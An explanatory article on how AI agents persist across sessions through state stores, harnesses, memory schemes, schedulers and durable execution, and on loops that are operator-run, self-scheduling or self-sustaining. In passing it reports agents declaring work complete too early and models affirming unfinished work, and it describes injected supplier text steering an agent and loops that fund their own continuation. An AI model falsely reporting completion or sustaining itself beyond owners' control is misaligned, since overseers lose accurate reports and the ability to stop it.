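# Persistence and self-sustaining loops in AI agents

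## What persistence means for a model that keeps nothing between calls

An AI agent is a computer program in which a language model chooses actions, such as running a command or editing a file, and ordinary software carries them out. Some agents work on one job for hours or days. In each call, the model receives text and produces text, and it retains nothing afterward. Any continuity the agent has comes from the software and files around the model.

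Each time a user sends a chatbot a new message, the chatbot's software sends the model the whole conversation again. If a user mentions that her name is Ana, the chatbot can still call her Ana ten minutes later because the name is in the text the model has just received, not because the model kept it. Anthropic's developer guide, *Using the Messages API*, explains that the Claude service is stateless by default, so developers send the full history with each request. They can also write Claude's earlier replies themselves, and Claude continues from those.

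One exchange of this kind, text in and text out, is an *invocation*. *Conversation state*, OpenAI's equivalent guide, likewise describes each request as "independent and stateless". OpenAI can also store the conversation on its servers, so that the developer sends only the new message and a reference to the earlier ones. But the model still receives all the earlier text as input at every turn, and OpenAI bills for it each time.

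The resending cannot go on indefinitely, because a model accepts only a limited amount of text per call. Developers measure this limit, the *context window*, in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. OpenAI counts the input, the output and the model's intermediate reasoning towards it. Its August 2024 version of GPT-4o has a window of 128,000 tokens, of which the output can take up at most 16,384. Later windows are much larger, but Osmani (2026) points out in the survey *Long-running Agents* that a long job can fill even a million tokens, and that the quality of the model's work declines well before the limit. An agent fills its window faster than a chatbot does, because the transcript includes every file it opens and every error message it triggers.

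A *session* is a run of invocations that share one growing transcript. It ends when the context window fills or the program stops, and the next session starts with an empty transcript. Anything that has to survive the break must be kept in a *state store*, which is anything outside the model that a later session can read, such as a file, a database, a code repository or a message board. The *harness* is the software that builds the model's input, carries out its actions, saves state and calls it again. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as the pair ⟨M, H⟩, a model plus a harness, and divides the harness into six parts: an interface through which the model receives observations, a manager for the context window, a control loop, an interface for actions, a store for state and artifacts, and a layer that verifies and governs the work.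 When discussing persistence, it helps to treat the store as separate from the harness, because a store often outlasts its harness. For example, a code repository stays readable after its owner has moved to a different agent.

### The loop as two equations

Let *t* number the invocations. Two equations then describe the whole process:

yₜ = M(xₜ, rₜ)

Sₜ₊₁ = U(Sₜ, yₜ, wₜ)

In the upper equation, M is the model and yₜ is its output. The current input xₜ contains the instructions, the newest message and the session's transcript so far, and rₜ is the part of the store that the harness loaded for this invocation. In the lower equation, Sₜ is the entire store before the invocation, wₜ is what comes back from the agent's actions (a test result, a web page, a customer's answer), and U is the procedure by which the agent's actions and the harness turn all this into the new store. A model usually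 picks its words partly at random, so M actually gives a probability for each possible output, but this doesn't affect anything below.

M has no subscript because, unless a developer retrains the model midway, invocation 1,000 uses the same M as invocation 1. Any difference in the information available to the agent therefore lies in x and r. rₜ is usually much smaller than Sₜ, so a fact can be in the store but have no effect if the harness did not load it. A false line from the store enters the model in the same form as a true one. The model may flag the line as suspicious and check it, but it has no separate memory of earlier calls to compare it with.

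The feedback term wₜ distinguishes the loop from a model that only processes its own output. Guo and colleagues treat this feedback as the defining property of an agent, so they exclude single model calls and fixed scripts that run the same way regardless of what happens.

### One job in three sessions

Suppose a company asks an agent to modernise its small software library for converting date formats. The store consists of a task list, a progress log and the code repository. This is a common arrangement. Anthropic describes one of its early harnesses, in which one agent broke a specification into a task list and another implemented the tasks one at a time, leaving artifacts for the next session. The details in the table are invented.

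| Session | Reads | Does | Writes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The owner's instruction; the code | Splits the job into four tasks; replaces the outdated test tool (task 1); runs the tests | The task list; the new test code; in the log, "Task 1 done, all 212 tests pass" |
| 2 | The instruction, the list, the log; the time-zone code | Rewrites the time-zone code (task 2); looks into why the date parser turns the year "07" into 1907 | The new code; in the log, "Task 2 done" and "Leave the 1907 rule alone, the birth registers depend on it" |
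| 3 | The instruction, the list, the log; the parser code | Rewrites the parser (task 3) and keeps the 1907 rule | The new code; in the log, "Task 3 done, only the documentation remains" |

Without the line about the birth registers, the model in session 3 opens the parser and finds a rule that turns "07" into 1907, which looks like a mistake in a modern program. It changes the rule and the one test that expected 1907, runs all 212 tests, sees them pass, and marks the task as done. Some weeks later, the company's archive lists a woman born in 1907 as born in 2007. In terms of the equations, the fact was in session 2's transcript, but U did not carry it into the store, so no later r could contain it.

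If the missing line had been "Task 2 done", the damage would have been slight. In session 3, the agent would have started on the time-zone code, found it already rewritten, and lost perhaps twenty minutes. The repository also shows that the task was done, whereas the reason for the 1907 rule existed only in the log. The harm from a gap in the log depends on whether the agent can later recover the missing fact from somewhere else, and reasons for decisions are much harder to recover from finished code than the decisions themselves.

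Real agents show both kinds of loss. ZenML's *Long-Running Agent Harness for Multi-Context Software Development*, which summarizes engineering work Anthropic published in November 2025, reports that when agents lost their memory between sessions, they left features half built, repeated work, and declared projects complete too early. Osmani repeats Anthropic's comparison to a software project whose engineers work in shifts, each arriving with no memory of the previous shift.

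### Persistence and the three grades of loop

*Persistence* means continuity of information, plan and goal across sessions, whatever its cause. In the library example, the log holds most of the information, the task list holds the plan, and the owner's instruction states the goal. An agent can keep some of these and lose others, for instance by keeping perfect notes but losing track of their purpose. Osmani describes how this can happen when the harness summarises the original goal and later summarises the summary, losing some of the meaning each time.

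The phrase "whatever its cause" is there because a system can persist without wanting to. If a clerk pastes yesterday's notes into a fresh chat every morning, the resulting system has persistence because of the clerk. It is therefore more informative to ask where the next call comes from, and loops fall into three grades on that basis.

In an *operator-run loop*, people choose when to call the model, either directly or through software, and pay for the calls. For example, a shop owner might set a timer once to have an agent sort customer emails at two every night, and pay a monthly bill for it. Osmani describes setups in which a scheduler starts the agent every few hours, and the agent adds to its stored state and raises an alert if a figure crosses a threshold. A script that keeps calling an agent until the task list is empty is also an operator-run loop, however long it runs, because a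 person wrote the rule for when to call the agent.

In a *self-scheduling loop*, the agent sets its own next call and its own tasks, using resources that others supply. For example, an agent watching for a cheap flight finds prices steady on Monday and schedules its next check for Wednesday. On Wednesday prices start to change, so it checks again within the hour and adds a task to check a neighbouring airport. The traveller's subscription pays for all these checks, although she didn't choose when they happened.

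A *self-sustaining loop* uses its own activity to secure its next call, the state that call needs and the resources to pay for it. For example, an agent might translate menus for restaurants, use their payments to cover its model calls and rented server, back up its own files, and renew the server rental before it lapses. The loop is self-sustaining only if the agent does all of this. If a friend's credit card covers the server, the loop is self-scheduling, even if the translations earn a profit on paper.

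A practical way to tell the grades apart is to ask what would end the loop if everyone stopped attending to it. The email agent would stop when the shop's timer or payments stopped. The flight agent could keep choosing its own times until the traveller's subscription ran out. The menu agent would continue until its customers left or somebody intervened. This test doesn't measure the quality of the work. An operator-run loop may produce excellent software, and a loop with secure funding could spend it on rearranging the same to-do list. There are three separate questions, and a yes to one is weak evidence for the others: whether an agent can continue, whether it completes its plan, and whether it could continue without people supplying the calls, money and machines.

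### Task difficulty, running time and the life of the store

Reports about "long-running" agents often mix up three lengths of time. Osmani separates long-horizon reasoning, long-running execution and persistent agency, and each has its own timescale.

The difficulty of a task is usually measured by how long a skilled person would need to do it. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, uses this measure for its *time horizon*, the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. A task that takes a person a day counts as a day-long task even if an agent finishes it in twenty minutes.

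Running time is how long an agent spends working. According to Osmani, Anthropic announced that a Claude Sonnet model had coded autonomously for more than 30 hours in internal tests, and that one run produced an 11,000-line chat application in the style of Slack. The 30 hours of running time don't show how long a programmer would have needed to write the same application, or whether it was any good. A monitoring agent can run for a month without doing anything that would take a person more than two minutes. Running time also differs from calendar time. Osmani notes that an agent waiting for a manager's approval can sit idle for hours and use no computing power.

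How long the store lasts is a third matter, and it is often just a provider's setting. A trial Anthropic feature keeps a conversation on the company's servers until five minutes after the last request. OpenAI saves a model's responses for 30 days by default, but this limit doesn't apply to responses that a developer has attached to a lasting conversation object. A code repository lasts as long as someone maintains the disk. A ten-year-old log gives an agent access to ten years of history, but it isn't evidence that the agent can carry out a ten-year plan.

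### The first looping agents

Two programs made the idea famous in the spring of 2023. Toran Bruce Richards, a developer in Edinburgh, released Auto-GPT (now usually AutoGPT) on 30 March, and Yohei Nakajima, a venture capitalist in Seattle, released BabyAGI at about the same time, as Kahn (2023) recounts in *BabyAGI is taking Silicon Valley by storm. Should we be scared?* Nakajima told Fast Company Middle East that he modelled BabyAGI on his own working day, in which he did the first task on his list, added new ones as they came up, and reordered the list at night. BabyAGI made separate calls to OpenAI's GPT-4 to carry out a task, write new tasks based on the result, and reorder the list, and it stored past results in a database. The program wrote its own tasks, but a fixed script made the calls one after another and the user paid for each, so by the definitions above this was still an operator-run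 loop. Kahn reported that large accidental bills were the most immediate risk. GPT-4 usually wrote a sensible list, but *Reinforcement learning, explained with a minimum of math and jargon* (Understanding AI, 2025) describes how it would then make a small mistake early on, fail to correct it and become more and more confused. One reviewer found that BabyAGI kept rewriting its first task and never reached the second. AutoGPT users similarly complained that it got stuck in loops, according to Analytics India Magazine. By the end of 2023 most people had given up on both programs.

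Part of the trouble was that the agents received so little information from the world. Nakajima's original version did not act on its own answers at all, and LangChain's *BabyAGI*, a tutorial for a later implementation, warns that without tools the program writes its task list and then gets no concrete results. In such a loop wₜ is close to empty, and the store fills up with the model's own earlier output. Sequoia Capital's *Agents on the Brain*, written from an investor's perspective, also says that the agents invented steps or repeated a task because they had little external feedback. *On AutoGPT*, an early commentary, however, considers the repetition easy enough to fix.

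### Two intuitions about memory

The early failures fit two opposed views of what long-term agency needs. One view is that agents need memory. Models can already do the individual steps, but they fail at long jobs because each session starts blank. "Every new context window is amnesia", as the practitioner Artem Bredikhin put it (quoted in InfoQ, 2026). Zhou, Chai and colleagues (2026), in *Externalization in LLM Agents*, illustrate the idea with a shopping list, which doesn't improve the shopper's memory but lets her recognise what to buy instead of having to recall it. They argue that an external memory store likewise turns a hard problem for the model into an easier one, and that many of the largest gains in reliability have come from such changes around the model rather than changes to the model itself.

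The opposing view is that memory only carries a model's errors forward. If yₜ contains a mistake, U writes it into the store, and the same M that made the mistake reads it back as a fact. Session 2 in the library example might have been wrong about the birth registers, in which case session 3 would have preserved a real bug because it relied on the log. Osmani describes a version of this in production systems, where an agent picks up a shortcut from a few unusual cases and then applies it everywhere. He also reports that models tend to answer yes when asked whether they have finished, which makes the log entries they write less reliable.

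Older research supports the worry. Understanding AI describes how Stephane Ross, as a graduate student, trained a neural network to steer a car in a video game by imitating his own driving. The network would drift slightly off the middle of the road into positions Ross had rarely been in, where it made larger mistakes, until the car left the track. Ross and his adviser Drew Bagnell called these compounding errors. They fixed the problem by letting the network drive while Ross supplied the right steering whenever it strayed, and after a few laps it stayed on the road. So errors need not compound if the system has learned to recover from them. Understanding AI attributes much of the improvement in agents since 2024 to training by trial and error, which gives models practice in recovering from mistakes. The company StackBlitz tried to build a coding product in early 2024 and found the models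 too inaccurate, but succeeded with models released in the middle of that year.

The results from AutoGPT and BabyAGI don't settle which of the two views is right. Both failed despite having a store, which suggests that memory isn't sufficient, but they also had a weak model and hardly any feedback. Anthropic's later harness passed task lists and artifacts from session to session, yet on more complex tasks the agent still tended to go wrong over time. The answer may also depend on the model. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 rushed to finish its work as it neared the end of its context window, so the engineers had the harness restart it with a clean one. They warn that such workarounds become outdated as models improve. A fair test would give one model the same job with and without a store, and vary how much outside correction it gets. If memory is what agents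 lack, the store should help in every condition. But if the store mostly passes errors along, it should help only where something outside the model, such as a test suite or a customer, catches the mistakes before the next session reads them.

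## How current agents store state and get called again

Between calls, an agent's software has to update the store (U in the equations above), choose the part of it that the model will read (rₜ), and start the next call. Companies and researchers have published designs and manuals for these steps. These documents are good evidence that the mechanisms exist and of how their makers intend them to work, but poor evidence that agents finish their plans. Only experiments can show whether stored state improves the results.

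### Compaction and note files

*Compaction* replaces a long transcript with a shorter summary so that the agent can keep working within its context window. The harness usually decides when to do this by counting tokens. As the transcript nears the limit, the harness makes an extra call in which the model summarises the work so far, then starts a fresh transcript with the summary at the top. The model reads the summary in every later call, so the agent doesn't have to search for it.

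Compression loses detail. Suppose session 2 of the library job had reached 150,000 tokens and the model had compressed them to 2,500. It might have reduced a long investigation to "Checked the date parser, no change needed", which is a fair summary but leaves out the birth registers. Summaries also tend to omit exact figures and failed attempts, and an agent with no record of a failed attempt may well repeat it.

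A harness can reduce this problem by keeping the original text somewhere else. According to aicentral's *The Agentic Runtime*, Anthropic's hosted service for long-running agents writes every event to a log outside the context window, so the harness can shorten the transcript and still fetch old events later. The passage about the registers would then still exist, but the summary would contain no sign that there was anything to fetch.

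An agent can keep its own record in note files as it works. The developer usually specifies which files to keep, and the model chooses the words. The next session finds the files because they have fixed names and the harness or the instructions point to them. Anthropic's coding harness passes work from one session to the next, a step called the *handoff*, through a feature list, a progress file and the saved versions of the code. According to AI Engineer, an organisation that runs conferences for developers, shortening the conversation had not been enough by itself, because the agent still tended to declare the work finished too early. So the harness also has the agent run a basic check of the whole program at each handoff and test each feature before marking it complete. Test results are better evidence that a feature is complete than the model's own opinion, because they come from outside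 the model.

Notes typically leave out the reasons for decisions. The model has to predict what a reader with no memory of the session will need, and a reason can seem too obvious to record when the evidence is still in the transcript. Notes also become outdated, because a line that is no longer true stays in the file until somebody deletes it.

The crudest design of this kind worked better than many people expected. PHP Architect's *Introduction to Loop Engineering* (2026) traces it to the developer Geoffrey Huntley, who named it the "Ralph Wiggum method" in mid-2025. A short script repeatedly starts the agent and gives it the same goal. All progress has to be saved in files. Because the script supplies the original goal each time, the goal can't lose detail through repeated summaries, although the agent can still misread it. By spring 2026 the method had become a supported feature, called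 Goals in OpenAI's coding agent Codex and available as a command in Anthropic's Claude Code.

Whether an agent needs any one of these mechanisms depends partly on the model. According to aicentral, Anthropic's engineers built in restarts because Claude Sonnet 4.5 rushed to finish near the end of its context window, and the restarts became unnecessary with Opus 4.5, which no longer did this.

### Moving text in and out of the window

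*MemGPT* (Packer, Wooders and colleagues, 2023) borrows a technique from operating systems, which can run a large program on a computer with little fast memory by keeping most of the program on disk and loading pieces as needed. MemGPT treats the context window as the fast memory and a database as the disk. The window holds fixed instructions, a small editable block of key facts, and a queue of recent messages. The database holds the full message history and a general archive, both of which the model can search.

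When the context window is about 70% full, the harness inserts a warning that space is running short, and the model can call functions to copy facts into the editable block or the archive. When the window is full, the harness replaces a large batch of the oldest messages with a summary. The removed messages stay in the history. The model retrieves stored text by calling a search function, which returns results a page at a time so that a broad search can't fill the window.

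In this design the model decides most of what goes into long-term storage and when to look there, while the harness enforces the limit. Very little text disappears, but the agent tends to lose track of which facts are stored. For example, searching the history for "1907" finds the message about the registers, but the model may miss it if it searches for "parser bugs" or doesn't search at all.

Park, O'Brien and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Agents*, left the choice to a formula instead. They built a simulated village with 25 characters, each run by a language model, and their program recorded what each character saw and did as a list of dated sentences. Before a character acted, the program gave every memory a score:

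score = α₁ · recency + α₂ · importance + α₃ · relevance

The researchers set all three weights to 1. Recency is 0.995ʰ, where h is the number of simulated hours since the program last retrieved the memory, so each retrieval resets the memory's recency. Importance is a rating from 1 to 10 that the model gives when the memory is created, with brushing one's teeth near the bottom and a break-up near the top. Relevance is the similarity in meaning between the memory and the present situation, which the program calculates by turning both into lists of numbers and measuring the angle between them. The program rescales each of the three scores so that the lowest among the memories is 0 and the highest is 1, then adds them up. It puts as many of the top-scoring memories into the model's input as will fit.

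Suppose the library agent used this scheme. It is about to rewrite the date parser and has three memories. The raw values are invented, and each arrow points from a raw value to its rescaled value.

| Memory | Hours since retrieved | Recency | Importance | Relevance | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Leave the 1907 rule alone, the birth registers depend on it" | 240 | 0.300 → 0 | 8 → 1 | 0.50 → 0.20 | 1.20 |
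| "Task 2 done" | 2 | 0.990 → 1 | 3 → 0.17 | 0.45 → 0 | 1.17 |
| "The parser tests take nine minutes" | 24 | 0.887 → 0.85 | 2 → 0 | 0.70 → 1 | 1.85 |

If the input has room for two memories, the model gets the note about the tests and the note about the registers, which beats "Task 2 done" by 0.03. Now suppose that ten days earlier, before anyone knew that the parser would come up, the model had rated the register note 5 for importance instead of 8. The note is still the most important of the three, so its score stays at 1.20. But "Task 2 done" now has a rescaled importance of (3 − 2)/(5 − 2) = 0.33, which raises its score to 1.33. The register note falls to third place, and the model rewrites the parser without seeing it.

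Park and colleagues' program records everything, so information is lost only when the program fails to retrieve it. It most often misses memories that are old, seldom recalled, or worded differently from the current situation. The model also periodically draws general conclusions from recent memories, which the program stores as memories too. This lets a character act on a pattern rather than a single event, but the program treats a mistaken conclusion the same as a real observation when choosing what to retrieve.

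### Graphs and saved skills

A graph memory, such as the one Rasmussen, Paliychuk and colleagues (2025) describe in *Zep*, stores facts as links between things. A model reads each new message, picks out the people and objects in it and the relations between them, and notes when each relation began or ended. If Ana tells an assistant in March that she works at a bank, and in June that she has moved to a museum, the software marks the bank link as ended but doesn't delete it. The agent can then say correctly where she worked in both April and July, whereas a plain text search might return both statements and leave the model to work out which applied when. To find a fact, the software both searches the text and follows links from one item to its neighbours.

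What gets stored depends on the model that does the extraction, which can lose information that is hard to express as a link. "I might leave the bank, but only if my sister moves back" is hard to store as a relation between two things, and a careless extraction records it as a plan to leave. Extraction can also merge two customers called Ana into one.

Saved skills hold procedures rather than facts. An early example is *Voyager* by Wang, Xie and colleagues (2023), a Minecraft agent that wrote small programs, kept the ones that passed a check, and later looked them up by their descriptions. Coding agents now keep skills in SKILL.md files, which PHP Architect recommends for conventions that developers would otherwise have to explain on every run. The harness typically shows the model a short description of each skill, and the model opens the full text when a description seems to match the task.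 According to Shivam (2026), in *Chatbots to always-on AI*, Google planned to begin turning Gems, its customised Gemini assistants, into skills in November 2026, so that Gemini would apply them when relevant.

People write many of these files, but agents can write them too. A skill often doesn't record the circumstances in which it worked. *Agentic AI Needs Durable Execution, Not Just Smarter Prompts* (2026) warns of "tool drift", in which a change to an outside service makes an agent perform worse without any obvious failure. For example, an agent that follows a procedure saved for last year's booking form may fill in this year's form wrongly and get no error message.

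### What starts the next call

This stored text has no effect until something invokes the agent. A chatbot runs when a person sends a message. Cloudflare's developer guide *Long-running agents* lists other triggers that its hosting platform accepts: a web request, a team member opening a dashboard, a call from another agent, an incoming email, or a stored alarm. In Cloudflare's example, a project-management agent runs at nine every morning to check deadlines, every half hour to check progress, and whenever the code-hosting service GitHub reports a change.

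Timers and events have different weaknesses. An agent that responds only to events costs nothing on a quiet day, but it can't notice that something has failed to happen. A customer who never replies doesn't generate an event, so only a timer can prompt the agent to chase her. A *heartbeat* is a timer that wakes an agent at set intervals whether or not anyone has written to it, and it costs money even when there is nothing to do. A heartbeat every 30 minutes makes 48 calls a day. If each call sends 10,000 tokens of instructions and notes, the model reads 480,000 tokens a day before doing any work. (Cloudflare also uses the word for a different mechanism, a signal that stops its platform from shutting down an agent in the middle of a job.)

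The agent can also schedule its own next call. This is a small technical step, since the model only has to call a function that stores a time and a task, and the same scheduler triggers the call later. But the loop is then self-scheduling rather than operator-run, because the agent decides when the next call happens.

Anthropic's guide *Building always-on agents* (November 2026) describes an always-on agent as an ordinary agent loop surrounded by five components: an event inbox, timers, memory, permissions and an outbox. According to the guide, the name is misleading because the agent runs only for short periods. Most of the time, no invocation is running and the agent consists of stored data. If sources call the agent directly, two events arriving together can start competing runs, and a crash can lose an event. To avoid these problems, each source adds its event to the inbox, a persistent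 list that is usually a database table, and a background program called a worker takes events from it.

For example, an email might wake an agent that manages a bicycle shop's supply of parts. At 14:03 a supplier writes that the next brake pads will arrive on 20 November, two weeks late. A small program saves the email to the inbox with a unique identifier and the status "waiting". The worker picks it up, changes the status to "running" and starts a session. The harness builds the input from the agent's standing instructions, the email, the stored notes on this supplier, and a list of what the agent may do without asking.

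The model checks the stock and finds 12 sets of pads, enough for about four days. It asks another supplier for a price, which its permissions allow. Buying needs consent from Marta, the shop's owner, so the agent writes her a question in the outbox, and the software sends it to her phone. The agent then sets a timer for nine the next morning and writes a note: "Pads late until 20 Nov. Asked Marta about the other supplier, check her answer at 9." The worker marks the event as done and the session ends.

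If the run took 40 seconds and the shop has 20 like it a day, the agent is active for about 13 minutes a day, less than 1% of the time. Cloudflare uses the same proportion to market its service. On a conventional rented server, the customer pays for the whole server even if the agent is idle 99% of the time, whereas 10,000 agents that each work 1% of the time need capacity for only about 100 at any moment.

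At nine the timer puts its own event in the inbox, and a new session begins with an empty transcript. If Marta answered in the evening, her reply has already started a separate run. The nine o'clock run has no record of that unless the evening run updated the note.

Anthropic attributes the recent revival of such agents to better judgement in the models and lower costs. It reports that Claude Opus 5.5 cost 78% less per solved task than Opus 5 on one benchmark of long coding tasks, compared with 40% less on typical workloads. These are the company's figures for its own product, and lower costs are little evidence that an agent stays useful when it runs for months.

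### Crashes, repeated actions and durable execution

Suppose the shop's server fails just after the agent has sent its question to Marta, before the worker has marked the event as done. When the server restarts, the worker finds an unfinished event and runs it again, so Marta gets the question twice. If the action had been an order for 200 brake pads, the shop would have ordered 400. In the equations, the action has changed the world, but its result wₜ never reached the store. *Agentic AI Needs Durable Execution* identifies this gap between acting and saving, which a smarter model doesn't close, as a source of duplicate emails, support tickets and payments.

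If the agent saves first and acts second, a crash between the two leaves an order that the shop's records show as placed but the supplier never received. The usual remedy is to attach a unique label to each request, so that the supplier's system can ignore any request whose label it has already received. Cloudflare offers such labels for incoming jobs, because an outside service may deliver the same notification more than once. This works only if the recipient checks the label, which an ordinary email inbox doesn't do.

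*Durable execution* is a more general way to recover from failures. Prakash (2026), in *Long-horizon agents and durable execution*, explains it with a stock-ordering agent that gets quotes, waits two days for a manager to approve the price, places the order, and waits three weeks for the goods. The software records the result of every step that interacts with the outside world. After a failure, the program restarts from the beginning, but it reads the recorded results of completed steps instead of repeating those actions.

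If the server fails after the manager's approval, the program runs again, reads the quotes, the choice of supplier and the approval from the record, and continues with the order. The record has to include the model's outputs, because another call to the model might return a different supplier from the one the manager approved. A step that started but has no recorded result runs again, so the unique labels are still necessary.

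Other designs preserve different things. On Cloudflare's platform, database entries and scheduled tasks survive a restart, but unsaved variables and half-finished web requests are lost. A developer can save checkpoints during a long job so that the agent resumes after the last completed phase. Anthropic keeps each session's log outside the harness. If the harness crashes, a new one fetches the log and continues from the last event. If the separate container that runs the agent's code fails, the harness reports the failure to Claude as an error, and Claude can try again in a new container.

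These methods protect the record of a task, which Prakash distinguishes from whether the task is correct. Conditions can change during a wait. For example, a manager approves a price of €4.10 on Monday, the supplier raises it to €5 on Wednesday, and the program resumes on Thursday with the approval intact but the price out of date. The agent can also miss an outcome, for instance when a supplier accepts an order but the confirmation gets lost. A developer may change the program while a task is waiting, so that the old record no longer fits the new steps. A supplier's message may also contain text that steers the model into doing something its owner never asked for, and the software will store that text along with everything else.

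Durable execution also preserves the model's mistakes. If the model reads "20 boxes" as "20 pads", the software records the misreading as the result of a completed step and reuses it after every restart. In the library example without the note about the registers, session 3 would have reached the same wrong birth year no matter how many times it crashed and resumed.

### The persistent agents of 2026

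Ordinary users can now buy much of this machinery, and the simplest products are operator-run loops. A Claude Code "routine" combines an instruction, a code repository and a trigger, which can be a schedule, an event on GitHub or a request from another program. When the trigger fires, Anthropic's servers start a full session, even if the developer's laptop is closed. ChatGPT's Scheduled Tasks can run once, repeat on a schedule, respond to an event or watch for changes, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Work, an agent built to finish the job*. In Tom's Guide's *I built a Claude agent to manage my inbox*, Lamis Mukta of Anthropic explains that Claude's scheduled tasks run in the cloud, whereas its "loops" stop when the user's laptop stops running.

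OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that people usually run on their own computers, made the heartbeat popular. It keeps its state in plain text files that the owner can read and edit, and that would stay intact if the model were swapped. Future Humanism, an enthusiastic user guide, gives a heartbeat interval of 15 to 30 minutes and describes three of the files. AGENTS.md contains instructions for the agent's behavior, HEARTBEAT.md lists what to check at each heartbeat, and MEMORY.md holds what the agent should remember. Another file, SOUL.md, describes the agent's character. The software loads these files into new sessions, so the "identity" that users notice from one day to the next is text that the model reads again each time, and the same model would have none of that character if the files were deleted.

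OpenClaw is an operator-run loop when it runs on a heartbeat and a checklist the owner wrote. It becomes self-scheduling if the owner lets the agent add timed jobs. In both cases the owner supplies the computer and pays for the model calls. OpenLife, a trial of agents that must support themselves, builds on OpenClaw.

OpenAI has gone further towards letting the agent choose its own tasks. In August 2026 Wired found code for an unreleased "Persistent mode" in Codex, as quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Is Developing a 'Persistent' AI Agent* (2026). In this mode Codex would continue "until put to sleep", whereas existing modes stop after minutes or hours even if the task is incomplete. Instructions in the code tell the agent to keep working after it answers a request, by creating follow-up tasks for itself and working on them across sessions. They also require the user's approval before the agent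 alters anything outside the user's own system. This would be a self-scheduling loop, but the code is evidence only of a design under test. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) for October describe several changes to Codex but don't mention the mode.

On 29 September, OpenAI released *dots*, personal agents inside ChatGPT that can keep working between conversations. Each has its own cloud computer and initially ran on GPT-6 Astra. The user gives the dot a goal, connects the apps it needs, and defines what it may do on its own. Since 28 October, some American users have also been able to text their dot, and the dot can text them first. According to *OpenAI's Dots explained* in The Indian Express, a dot without an assigned task does "proactive research" in the connected apps, but it can only read during this research, so it can't send messages, change anything in an app or control the browser.

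At launch, only certain Pro and business subscribers could use dots, and Pro users in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK could not. OpenAI soon extended access to those regions and to the $20-a-month Plus plan worldwide (*Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, 2 December). In one of OpenAI's examples, a dot notices a price cut on a television its user recently bought, checks the shop's price-match policy, and starts a refund request once the user approves.

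Dots belong among self-scheduling loops in that they choose what to look into. Their timing is harder to classify, because a user who gets an unexpected message can't tell whether the model chose the moment or a timer in OpenAI's software did. The resources clearly come from people, since OpenAI runs the computers and users need a paid plan. For the first month, OpenAI did not count dots' work towards eligible users' plan allowances, and it promised to share usage terms for each plan afterwards.

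Meta released its personal agent, Muse, in the United States on 8 September, according to Kiến Thức's *OpenAI ra mắt dots trên nền GPT-6 Astra* (2026). Muse works in its own virtual machine, remembers details from earlier conversations, and keeps working after the user closes the app. Google's Gemini Spark runs on Google's servers and can keep a spreadsheet or calendar up to date from standing instructions while the user's phone is off. Shivam, who compares both with OpenAI's dots, says that Muse returns to the user for decisions and approvals and Spark asks before spending money or sending email. From this description, both look like operator-run loops, because the user sets the job and the company's software keeps calling the model until the job is done. Either would count as self-scheduling if it began to set its own tasks and next calls.

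None of these products is a self-sustaining loop. Dots and Spark depend on computers that OpenAI and Google run, and a free Muse account continues only as long as Meta is willing to pay for it. Muse has also needed people's help. Meta has been testing a service in which human contractors take over some phone calls that the agent can't complete, such as calls to book an appointment. Muse also depends on access to other companies' websites. Amazon blocked it from its marketplace as an unauthorised agent and raised concerns about how it handled customers' login details, which Meta disputed. The block stopped Muse from shopping on Amazon but didn't erase its memory or prevent it from being called again.

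## What theory says about long plans carried by stored state

Software can already save an agent's text and call the model again. Mathematics can help work out how much such a loop could compute, and how its chance of finishing a plan falls as the plan gets longer. The answers depend on assumptions that real agents may not meet.

### A universal computer built from a language model

A model's context window is finite, so the number of different inputs it can receive is also finite, though enormous. If the model has no store and always gives the same output for the same input, it is equivalent to a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of internal states. A finite automaton can't, for example, check whether every opening bracket in a document has a matching closing bracket if the brackets can nest to any depth.

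Schuurmans (2023) proved in *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* that an external memory removes this limit. The proof uses a Turing machine, an imaginary computer with a fixed table of rules and an endless tape. At each step the machine reads one symbol on the tape, writes a symbol in its place, moves one cell left or right, and enters one of a fixed number of states. A universal Turing machine can imitate every other Turing machine, so with enough time and tape it can run any program a laptop can. Schuurmans chose one of the smallest known universal machines, which has 15 states and two symbols, and used Google's Flan-U-PaLM 540B as its table of rules without retraining the model.

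The memory is a dictionary that links names to pieces of text. One entry holds the next prompt, another holds the current position on the tape, and numbered entries hold the tape's symbols. In each cycle, the harness fetches the prompt, inserts the symbol at the current position and sends the result to the model. The model only has to work out one small if-statement and reply with a short line of coded instructions, such as the code for "write 0, move right, go to state B". The harness applies these to the dictionary and starts the next cycle, until the entry for the next prompt contains the word "halt".

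Fifteen states and two symbols give 30 combinations, but one state does the same thing whichever symbol it reads, which leaves 29 possible prompts. Schuurmans tried all 29 with the model's randomness switched off, and the model answered each one correctly. The machine never produces any other prompt, so each correct step leads to another correct step, and the simulation stays exact however long it runs.

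The harness contributed the memory, copied text in and out of prompts, and added or subtracted 1 to track the position. The combination is universal only because this memory is unlimited, unlike a real disk. To keep the harness from doing the hard part of the computation, Schuurmans restricted it to operations that a finite automaton could perform. *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (2024) nevertheless regards the harness's text-matching rules as a weakness of the result. It also argues that models don't need external memory to be universal, though such additions are useful in practice.

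This result is not evidence that agents are reliable, because Schuurmans could test every prompt the model would ever see, whereas an ordinary agent gets a new input on almost every call. Even the 29 prompts took effort, as some other models failed and Schuurmans could not get dependable answers to conditionals of the form "if this, do that, otherwise do something else". The proof also doesn't show whether an agent would choose a good plan, because a universal machine runs whatever program is on its tape. In the library example, it would carry out a plan to delete the 1907 rule just as it would a plan to keep it.

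### What a handoff has to carry

A plan continues across a handoff only if it meets the *sufficiency condition*: the store holds everything the next decision depends on, and the agent in the next session finds and trusts that information.

Two versions of the library project show what "holds" requires. In the first, the agent learns in session 2 that the birth registers depend on the 1907 rule. In the second, it learns that the rule is a typing error. If it doesn't record what it learned, session 3 receives the same text in both versions, so the model has the same probability *q* of changing the rule. It is wrong with probability *q* in the first version and 1 − *q* in the second. If the two versions are equally likely, it will be wrong half the time, whatever *q* is. A more capable model can't do better unless it gets the missing fact elsewhere, for example by asking the archive.

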